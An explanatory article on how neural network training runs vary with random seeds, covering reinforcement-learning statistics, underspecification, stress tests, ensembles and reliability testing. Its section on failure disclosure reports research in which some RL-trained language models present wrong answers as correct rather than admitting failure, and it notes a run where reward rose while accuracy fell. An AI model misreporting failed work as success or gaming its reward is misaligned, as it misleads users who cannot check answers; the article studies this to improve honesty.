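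A steady loss also does not determine which answers a model will give. In *PolyPythias*, models of the same size with different seeds mostly had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual questions. Agreement was about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, this means that two models choose differently on more than a third of the questions. These were small models that made many mistakes, so larger ones may agree more.

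### What developers publish about abandoned runs

The K2 Team released training logs and intermediate checkpoints for all six of its models, along with training data and code. Other researchers can therefore examine spikes that cannot be seen in the final weights. *K2-Horizon* says that developers rarely release the intermediate states and the decisions behind them, even for models whose weights are public. *K2-V2* describes the training of the most powerful models as increasingly a "black box". The team has an interest in making this comparison with other developers, since its own models are distinguished mainly by their openness.

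Large companies have published some information about training failures. Google's report on its PaLM model, for instance, identified one type of instability and proposed a remedy that many developers now use. But readers can't tell from a description of a remedy how often the developer needed it. To estimate a training success rate, an outsider would need to know how many full-size runs the company started, what counted as success, and how many runs it abandoned. To estimate how much extra training a successful run required, the outsider would also need the number of discarded steps. The finished model's loss curve contains none of this information.

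## Repeated runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network's own behaviour determines the data it learns from next, so a small difference between two runs can grow. By 2017 this variation had made it hard to tell whether one algorithm was better than another, because researchers usually compared only a few runs. When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, task scores are often very similar across runs. But behaviour that the training does not reward, such as admitting a mistake, can differ greatly between networks with similar scores.

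### How small differences grow

In reinforcement learning, the network tries something and a program or a person gives the result a score, called the reward. Training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, without needing examples of right answers. Two supervised training runs with different seeds still learn from the same examples, which push both networks towards the same answers. But a simulated robot in reinforcement learning that happens to hop early on mostly collects experience of hopping, and may never learn that running gets a higher reward.

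A classic urn puzzle illustrates the effect. The urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After many draws the share of red balls settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the early draws largely decide where. The urn favours neither colour, so it is a better model for behaviour that the reward ignores. If the reward favours one behaviour over another, it pulls different runs in the same direction.

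### Ten runs with identical settings

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO, a standard algorithm, to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A gap that large should be very rare when, as here, the groups differ only in their seeds.

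These figures exaggerate how unlikely the result was, because they are averages over the whole training curve rather than a test of the final scores. There are also only 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split would come up by chance 0.8% of the time. But comparing five runs with five could clearly mislead, and most researchers used no more than that. Of seven papers that Henderson and colleagues listed, four used five runs or fewer and one used between three and nine. One of the other two reported only its top five runs, and the other only its top two or three.

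Restarting BERT and keeping the best run was a reasonable way to get a usable network, but averaging only the best runs overstates how well a method usually works. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean. Scores also depended on the code. With the same default settings, three public versions of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah.

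### How many seeds a comparison needs

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five HalfCheetah runs, all using the same algorithm, DDPG. They still got p = 0.031, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Too few runs can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that add random noise in different places to make the robot explore. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The standard error of the difference is

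√(1,341²/5 + 990²/5) ≈ 745

The difference of 1,382 is 1.85 times its standard error. With so few runs, the t-test requires a ratio of about 2.3 for p to fall below 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. With ten runs of each and the same means and standard deviations, the standard error would fall to 527 and the ratio would rise to 2.6, above the 2.1 required for that number of runs.

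If the true difference is 1,382 points, a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in a direction chosen beforehand, will miss it 51% of the time with five runs of each version and 19% of the time with ten. When Colas and colleagues ran each version ten times, the means differed by 1,633 points, which was statistically significant. If scores follow a normal distribution, averaging only the best three of the first version's ten runs would typically have raised its score by about 1,160 points, enough to hide most of that difference.

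Smaller differences between methods take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided test, each method needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100. A standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is uncertain. In one example by Colas and colleagues, an estimate from five runs could lead researchers to plan seven runs when they need 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the calculation gives.

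Few researchers can do that many runs on a benchmark with dozens of tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) therefore recommends combining the evidence from all the tasks and reporting an interval instead of a single average. The interval is calculated with a method called the bootstrap. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing the same run to be drawn more than once, and then calculates an overall score. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. With only three runs per task, the interval is still too narrow. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, but they were comparing algorithms on a single task. Agarwal and Castro (2021) warned in *RLiable* that the usual evaluation standards might give a false sense of fast progress.

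One option for the overall score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. If eight runs score 0, 0, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 72, their ordinary mean is about 49, but their interquartile mean, which leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, is 63. The interquartile mean describes a typical run well and needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision. However, it doesn't show that a quarter of the runs failed completely, which a developer who can do only one run also needs to know. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes performance profiles, which show the share of runs that reach each possible score, so failed runs stay visible.

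### Stable and unstable scores in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Repeated runs usually start from the same trained weights, which probably helps keep them similar.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports coding experiments that compared three ways of choosing the tests used in training, with three seeds for each. A model with 32 billion weights solved 61.7% of hard problems at the first attempt with the strictest choice of tests and 61.6% with all of them, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.5 and 0.2 points. For a model with 7 billion weights, the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing answers to questions, reports similar stability. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the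 average score on five datasets by 0.0010, and the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.0054.

Three runs are enough to show that large differences are not routine, but they give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.5 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3.1.

The variation between runs also depends on the task. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to adjust an image shown to a model along with its instructions. On four tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.1 points over three seeds. On a fifth, which involved using tools, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%. The seed changed only the order of the training prompts and the random choices the model made when answering them.

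The error bars in a published table often leave out variation between training runs. They usually describe the uncertainty from testing one network on a limited number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large as this testing uncertainty. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) states that each of its training configurations ran only once and that its confidence intervals do not cover variation between runs, but many papers do not disclose such limits.

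### Runs that broke down

Published results also leave out many failed runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a long series of failures from training language models on one or a few processors. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This can happen when the reward measures only part of the task, because a network can learn to increase the reward without improving at the rest. Another run, which trained a model to search for information, broke down at step 30 when the variety of its outputs collapsed. A model that produces nearly the same output every time has few alternatives to learn from.

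Small tests also misled Verma, whose ranking of several networks on 36 examples changed when he tested them on 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 examples and about 4 points with 500. Choosing the highest-scoring of several networks or checkpoints makes the problem worse, because its score is often partly due to luck. One developer's experiences can't establish how often such runs fail, but they include the kinds of failure that most papers omit.

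### Whether a model admits failure

A reward usually covers only part of what users want. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies failure disclosure, in which a model acknowledges that it has not solved a problem. Users who cannot check an answer themselves need this information.

Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 10 and the target is 33, one solution is 10 × (5 − 2) + 3. A program can check any answer, so it is always clear whether the model failed.

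Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, of which 865 contained correct solutions and 135 ended with a report of failure. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the resulting model, and repeated this stage 20 times with different seeds. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles. Training made attempts more likely if they scored above the average for their puzzle, and less likely if they scored below it. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so an admission of failure received no more reward than a false claim of success.

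Feng and colleagues measured disclosure by giving every finished network the same 20 puzzles, 24 times each, and using a program to search the failed attempts for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest". A person independently labelled 97 examples. The program agreed with 80 of these labels and never counted an admission that the person had rejected, so it missed some admissions but rarely, if ever, counted false ones.

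The 20 networks succeeded on 34% to 49% of attempts, but the share of failures they disclosed ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation was 4.7 percentage points for success and 18.5 for disclosure, a ratio of 3.9 (95% interval 2.6 to 5.5). Each network failed about 250 to 320 times, so if the attempts were independent, chance in the test alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points in disclosure.

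Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% afterwards, with ten networks above the starting level and ten below it. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that little had changed. Task skill was almost uncorrelated with disclosure (about −0.03).

Feng and colleagues had chosen the 20 puzzles because the starting model failed on them and admitted it, which might have exaggerated the spread. But on 80 other puzzles, the networks' disclosure rates still ranged from 12% to 88%. On the full set of 100, the networks solved between 65% and 78%, a spread no larger than random variation in the test would produce.

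The table shows the results for other models, tasks and algorithms. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last column gives the standard deviation of disclosure divided by that of solving.

| Setting | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26% to 90% | 34% to 49% | 3.9 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7% to 90% | 38% to 49% | 7.5 |
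| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0% to 99% | 46% to 61% | 7.9 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0% to 77% | 15% to 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 6% to 63% | 30% to 62% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B with PPO, Countdown | 8 | 67% to 81% | 23% to 26% | 3.6 |

The two larger models also varied widely in skill, so they are weaker evidence that disclosure is unusually unstable. The 32B model had no special training in reporting failure and relied on an instruction in the prompt. In smaller tests of three runs each, Gemma and Phi models did not vary as widely in disclosure. Phi-4 consistently reported failure, although its skill varied.

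Networks that did not report failure either gave a wrong answer without comment or presented it as correct. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures among the 1.5B networks and 2% to 59% among the 7B networks.

### Rounding errors and neutral phrases

Feng and colleagues also found that networks could diverge even with the same seed, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

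Six versions of a training run used the same seed and data but calculated each training step in chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts. In exact arithmetic, all six would be identical. But the finished networks admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures and solved between 33% and 46% of attempts. Repeating a run with the same chunk size on the same type of processor gave exactly the same result in all five trials, so differences in rounding must have caused the divergence.

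Networks can also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in the model's later attempts. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten networks. This was the widest range in eight such tests, which had a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The ten networks also solved between 46% and 72% of a set of puzzles, so skill was not entirely stable in this case.

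Another experiment suggests that admissions of failure are not the only behaviour that varies between runs. Feng and colleagues put the phrase "Thanks for the question" in a random half of the training examples used before reinforcement learning. The reward did not depend on the phrase, and the 20 finished networks used it between 0% and 90% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with a marker in each prompt that showed whether the phrase should appear. The reward still did not depend on the phrase, but 19 of the 20 networks followed the rule perfectly. The initial training had evidently specified the behaviour clearly enough for it to survive reinforcement learning. Supervised training can also leave important behaviour unspecified, as the next section describes.

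The way training assigns credit can also discourage a network from admitting failure. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each failed attempt is then 0.25 below average, so training makes all of its words less likely, including any admission of failure. Removing this penalty did not detectably reduce the variation between runs, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points. The penalty may affect how often a network admits failure without causing the large differences between runs.

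### The cost of making disclosure consistent

To reduce the variation, Feng and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed attempts in the correct format. If the starting model gives a word or word fragment probability q and the current model gives it probability p, the penalty is proportional to

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

This is zero when the probabilities match, and about 0.31 when p is half of q. They call the method anchoring.

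| Setting | Standard deviation of disclosure, without anchoring | With anchoring | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | about 35 points | about 10 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | +6.9 points |

Part of the improvement on Countdown with the 1.5B model came from slower learning. At step 150, when the unanchored networks were about as skilled as the anchored ones, their standard deviation was 13.9 points, compared with 8.9 with anchoring, so anchoring did more than slow training down. The 7B model's gain in skill comes from one task, and Feng and colleagues do not claim that anchoring has no drawbacks for larger models.

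Anchoring preserves the starting model's behaviour, so it can help only if that behaviour was good. With the 1.5B model, networks presented a wrong answer as correct in 18% of failures on average, the same as without anchoring. With the 7B model, anchoring reduced this share from 27% to 14%.

A more direct remedy is to reward honest reports of failure. This requires someone to anticipate the behaviour and score it reliably. The model must also keep producing such reports during training, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. In coding experiments, a reward alone did not restore accurate failure reports once the model had stopped making them.

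### Testing one run and trusting another

A test result for one trained network may not hold for another trained by the same procedure. If scores are normally distributed with the standard deviations from the main Countdown experiment, two retrained networks would differ on average by about 5 points in skill and about 21 points in disclosure.

To measure a training procedure rather than a single network, a developer has to repeat the training. In this setting, the developer would need about four runs to estimate average skill to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 53 runs to estimate average disclosure with the same precision. Even a precise average would not show how the next network will behave, so the developer would still have to test that network separately.

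Testing a network before training ends is a poor substitute for testing it afterwards. In the main experiment, the networks' ranking by disclosure at step 150 had a correlation of only 0.14 with their ranking at step 300. For three of the 1.5B networks that trained for another 300 steps, the phrase search found admissions in 4%, 0% and 0% of failures by the end. A broader search found admissions in 10% to 22%, so some of the apparent decline was a change of wording.

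These experiments show that developers cannot safely assume a retrained network has kept an untested behaviour just because its task score is unchanged. They used puzzles and fairly small models, so they do not establish how common the problem is in widely used systems. A developer could train several networks and keep the one that most reliably admits failure, but would first have to measure disclosure in each. In the main Countdown experiment, choosing the network with the best task score would have left the level of disclosure almost entirely to chance.

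## Classifiers that pass the same test and behave differently

Training an ordinary image classifier with well-chosen settings almost never fails, and networks trained from different random seeds score nearly the same on a held-out test. Most of the small differences in score come from the limited number of test images. But networks with equal scores can behave very differently on inputs unlike the training data, because training doesn't determine their behavior there.

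### Ten thousand runs without a failure

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network on it with 10,000 seeds for about 30 seconds each, and then with 500 seeds for about a minute each. He also adapted three pre-trained networks to ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, using 50 seeds for each network. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

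| Training | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, pre-trained with labels | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, pre-trained without labels | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, a transformer pre-trained without labels | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

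Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10, and the worst of the 10,000 short runs got 89%. If the accuracy required for success is set at 89% or lower, no run failed, and the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate of this procedure below 0.03%. The ImageNet rows probably understate the variation, as Picard acknowledges, because all 50 runs of each network started from the same pre-trained weights and only the output layer was new.

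Picard worries more about the extremes. The best and worst short runs differ by 1.82 percentage points, or 182 test images, and computer vision researchers would widely accept a gain of that size as a real advance. The field's major conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, most from researchers who have adjusted their networks many times by trial and error. Picard suggests that together these researchers may be searching for lucky seeds without meaning to.

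### Failures that remain after tuning

Picard spent half of his computing budget looking for a design and settings that worked well. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, measured how often training fails after a more systematic search. They compared 15 optimisers on eight tasks with four learning-rate schedules. For each of the 480 combinations, they tried 25, 50 or 75 settings with one seed, then repeated the best setting with ten seeds.

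That makes 4,800 runs for each size of search, of which 18, 24 and 17 diverged. Schmidt and colleagues put the rate at roughly 0.5%. One of the ten seeds had been used to select the setting, so it could hardly have diverged. Without that seed, there were 59 failures in 12,960 runs, or 0.46%. More than half of the 59 came from plain stochastic gradient descent. Schmidt and colleagues show how a search can cause such failures. Accuracy often improves as the learning rate rises, until it reaches a range where some seeds work and others diverge. A search that tries each setting once may pick a rate in that range because the one seed it tried happened to work.

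The 0.5% figure applies only to tuned settings, and it seems to miss some runs that failed without diverging. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the Adagrad optimiser averaged 43.6% accuracy over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Two runs at 1%, the score for guessing, and eight at about 54% would produce these numbers. This test used a constant learning rate, and none of the 59 divergent runs did, so the count of divergent runs probably leaves out both failed runs.

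### Choosing the best of many seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that seeds are mostly not intrinsically better or worse than one another when networks are trained for long enough. Picard had concluded otherwise from the steady spread of scores late in training. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each. Their mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. When he split the 10,000 test images in half, the networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best network on the first half was below average on the second.

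The explanation is that the networks make their errors almost independently. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If success on one has nothing to do with success on the other, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. Each image is therefore like the toss of a biased coin, and a network's score is the average of 10,000 tosses. If eᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong, and n is the number of images, the variance of the score should be

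(1/n²) × the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) over all images

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value is 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences between the networks. Subtracting the variances gives √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, which is the standard deviation in accuracy we would expect between seeds with unlimited test images. Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033.

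If a developer trains 100 networks and reports the best, its score is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. This raises the reported accuracy by 2.5 × 0.149, or 0.37 points. Only about 5% of that gain carries over to new images, because real differences between the networks account for only (0.033/0.149)² of the variance in scores.

| Seeds tried | Rise in reported accuracy | Rise on new images |
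|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 points | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 0.37 points | 0.02 points |
| 10,000 | 0.57 points | 0.03 points |

With 100 seeds, the developer would report 94.79% for a network that gets about 94.44% of new images right. A rival who trained the same network once in the same way would report a score 0.35 to 0.4 points lower on average. Reporting the mean over all seeds avoids this bias. So does choosing the seed on one set of images and reporting its score on another.

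Choosing the best seed works much better when the networks really differ in quality. After only four epochs of training, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and Jordan estimates that real differences between networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. About 86% of the gain from choosing a seed would then carry over to new data. The share is the same for the larger BERT on a paraphrase task, where some runs fail and create real differences, but only 7% for the smaller, more stable BERT. This supports the practice of restarting the larger model and keeping the best run. Picard's networks trained for less time than Jordan's and were less accurate, so his seeds may also have differed slightly in quality.

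### What training leaves undecided

Networks with equal accuracy still give different answers. Jordan changed a single starting weight by 0.1%, kept everything else the same, and trained for 128 epochs. The resulting network differed from the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. On ordinary test images, the differences are scattered and have little effect on the total score, but on other kinds of input they can follow a pattern.

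D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct networks with equally good held-out scores. The pipeline includes everything from the data to the final check. If the check uses only data like the training data, it cannot distinguish between these networks, and the one the developer gets depends on details such as the random seed.

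A network with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it returns w₁ × (first input) + w₂ × (second input), and the right answer is always the first input. In the training data, the second input is a copy of the first, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

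Both networks get a perfect score on held-out data, where the second input is still a copy of the first. If the copying fails during use and the inputs are 1 and 0, the right answer is 1, but one network returns 0.7 and the other 0.2. A million more training examples with matching inputs would not change this, but a single example in which the inputs differ would.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. If the labels in a medical dataset are wrong in a consistent way, every run learns the same mistake, so comparing runs with different seeds won't expose it. With underspecification, a good network is consistent with the training data, and some seeds may produce one.

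### Stress tests

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks on the same data, with the same design and settings, changing little besides the random seed. They confirmed that the networks had similar scores on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a known way.

| Field | Task | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
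| Photographs | Name the object | ImageNet-C, with blur and other artificial damage, and ObjectNet, with everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places |
| Eye medicine | Find signs of diabetic disease in images of the retina | Images from a type of camera missing from the training data |
| Skin medicine | Identify skin conditions | Separate scores for different skin types |
| Language | Several tasks using BERT | Whether the outputs depend on gender stereotypes |

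In each field, networks that scored equally well on the ordinary test could behave differently on a stress test. A hospital's retrained classifier, for example, might do worse on images from a new camera even if its overall score had not changed. D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in models that predict clinical risk from patients' records and in medical genomics.

Jordan measured the effect for photographs with far more runs, training 1,000 networks on ImageNet. He estimated how much their real accuracy varied on five sets of images, after removing the noise caused by each set's limited number of images.

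| Images | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, new images meant to match the originals | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, with art and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, with drawings | 0.257 points |

The variation is more than seven times as large on drawings as on ordinary images, which confirms that the networks differ more on unfamiliar images. But a quarter of a percentage point would rarely matter to users, so these results do not show that the choice of seed is a serious problem for this kind of classifier.

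The differences were much larger in an experiment by McCoy and co-authors, which D'Amour and colleagues cite. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to classify whether one sentence implies another. The 100 classifiers scored nearly the same on the ordinary test but very differently on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The judge thanked the witness" does not imply "The witness thanked the judge", but a network that has learned to compare only which words appear will label this pair as an implication.

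That shortcut barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary test. If one pair in 1,000 has this form, a network that gets all such pairs wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

### Two clusters of runs on longer sums

Results can also split into two groups, with few networks in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to count and to add. The training examples had lengths of up to 30 for counting and 35 for addition, and the test examples had lengths of 60 and 40, respectively. To make longer sums easier, the networks wrote the answer's digits in reverse order and received hints marking each digit's position.

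At many network sizes, the results on 40-digit addition formed a high cluster and a low one. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the long sums right. Networks with one layer added numbers of the lengths seen in training perfectly but never learned to add longer ones. With eight attention heads (parallel units that compare positions in the text) in each layer, the high cluster appeared at three layers. Beyond that size, larger networks were more likely to reach the high cluster, but each network's result still depended on the random seed.

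Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, which could have exaggerated the split. A network that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, would get only 1.5% of 40-digit answers right, while one at 99% would get 67%. To rule this out, they also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its symbols, which changes smoothly as the network improves. The scores still formed two clusters, so strict marking alone doesn't explain the split.

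Variation between training runs also affects how researchers interpret the benefits of size. They usually train one network at each size, so a sudden jump in score can look like an ability that appears at a particular size. Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. Researchers who train one network at each size will see a jump from failure to success 36% of the time, and they will see the larger network do worse 16% of the time. Both results come from the same moderate rise in the success rate.

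### Larger pre-trained models

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two pre-trained language models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. For each run, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training the whole network. They trained on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

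When 5% of the data were exam questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model was already consistent at 10%. The smaller model's loss also split into two clusters. The dip test gave p < 0.001, which is much stronger evidence than the ten runs of the web-browsing model provided.

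This suggests that a larger pre-trained model needs fewer examples before every seed learns the format. The larger model's seeds still split into two clusters when exam questions made up a smaller share of the data. Some of the larger model's advantage may also come from longer training, since it trained for five epochs and the smaller model for two. 80 successes out of 80 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

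Most of the models that succeeded had learned to give a valid answer, which is a modest achievement. Their accuracy and how well they behaved on unusual questions could still vary between seeds. For example, how often language models reported failure varied widely, even among models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pre-training can also make networks agree on a wrong answer. In the two-weight example, runs that start from the same weights end at the same weights. If pre-training leaves the weights at (0.3, −0.1), every fine-tuned copy will return 0.7 where the right answer is 1. A developer who compares only these copies will find no variation, although another pre-training run might have led to an answer of 0.2. Fine-tuning one pre-trained model with many seeds therefore measures only part of the variation that training can produce.

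### When differences average out

Small differences between networks may cancel out over many inputs. Jordan's results support this for ordinary images, where the networks make nearly independent errors. Two networks may disagree on one image in 20 and still give the same number of right answers over a year's use, so someone sorting holiday photographs could use either one.

But the objection assumes that a network's errors on different inputs are independent. Suppose that networks from a given procedure on average get half the inputs of some type wrong. With independent errors, the standard deviation of accuracy across networks on 10,000 such inputs is 0.5 percentage points. If the errors on any two inputs have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is 5 points, and adding more inputs hardly reduces it. Shortcuts create this kind of correlation, because a network that ignores word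 order will get nearly every swapped sentence wrong.

Average accuracy also matters less to a person who depends on one result. If two equally accurate classifiers give different results for a patient's scan, it doesn't help that patient that both make the same number of errors across the whole hospital.

### Better tests, constraints and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to add stress tests and keep only networks that pass them. This works for a weakness that someone has thought of. A developer who tests swapped sentences can choose a classifier that handles them, if some seeds produce one. But success on one stress test does little to predict success on others. Among Jordan's 1,000 networks, accuracy on one set of images explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on another for nearly every pair of sets. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at 14%, probably because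 both contain many drawings. Choosing a network for its performance on drawings would therefore barely improve performance on objects at odd angles.

Selecting a network by stress test also creates the same bias as selecting the best seed, so the developer needs fresh examples to measure how well the chosen network performs.

Developers can also design training to determine more of the behaviour in advance. They commonly train image classifiers on altered copies of each picture, which may be flipped, shifted slightly or partly covered. The label stays the same, so the network learns that these changes do not matter. Jordan compared networks trained without altered copies to networks trained with them on only a fifth of the images. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without the altered copies. He does not know exactly why. Such help has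 limits, since the networks in the addition experiments had reversed digits and position hints and still split into two clusters.

A constraint can also remove the variation without giving the right behaviour. Many developers add a small penalty for large weights. In the two-weight example, this pushes every run to (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights that add up to 1. All the networks then return 0.5 where the right answer is 1. To get the right answer, the developer has to know that the second input is unreliable and build that into the training, for instance by adding examples in which the two inputs differ.

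An ensemble combines the answers of several networks, which reduces the effect of any one seed. Jordan's networks trained without altered images averaged 87.5% accuracy individually but reached 91.2% as a large ensemble. The drawback is that every network in the ensemble has to be trained and run. Voting also favours whatever most networks do, so if 70 of 100 classifiers ignore word order, the ensemble will too. In long addition, a minority of good networks could still win the vote if the others all made different mistakes.

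Disagreement within an ensemble may be more useful than its vote, because it shows where the training data didn't determine the answer. If 70 classifiers answer yes and 30 answer no, a person can check the case. For ordinary images, Jordan describes a close match between the share of networks that choose a label and how often that label is correct. For example, of the images that 30% to 40% of networks call a cat, about 30% to 40% are cats. This match is not guaranteed for unfamiliar inputs.

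Looking for disagreement between networks does not reveal a mistake that they all share. If the second input in the two-weight example is always ten times the first, instead of an exact copy, gradient descent changes the second weight ten times as fast. Every run that starts with weights close to zero then ends near (0.01, 0.099), where the second input contributes 99% of the output. All the networks return about 0.01 when the inputs are 1 and 0, and their agreement makes this wrong answer look reliable.

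## Failure-free testing of aircraft software and self-driving cars

Testing a system under real operating conditions can reveal mistakes that comparing several networks would miss because the networks all share them. But the amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the strictness of the reliability target. For fatal failures, it soon exceeds what anyone can do before the system enters service.

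### One failure per billion hours

US aviation guidance limits civil airliners to one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The limit formally excludes software faults, but these can kill passengers too. If software is tested without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 divided by the hours tested. Showing that it meets the one-in-a-billion limit would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

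Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. One failure is too few to separate good systems from bad ones, so a test with acceptable error rates would have to run until the third failure, which would take about 342 years.

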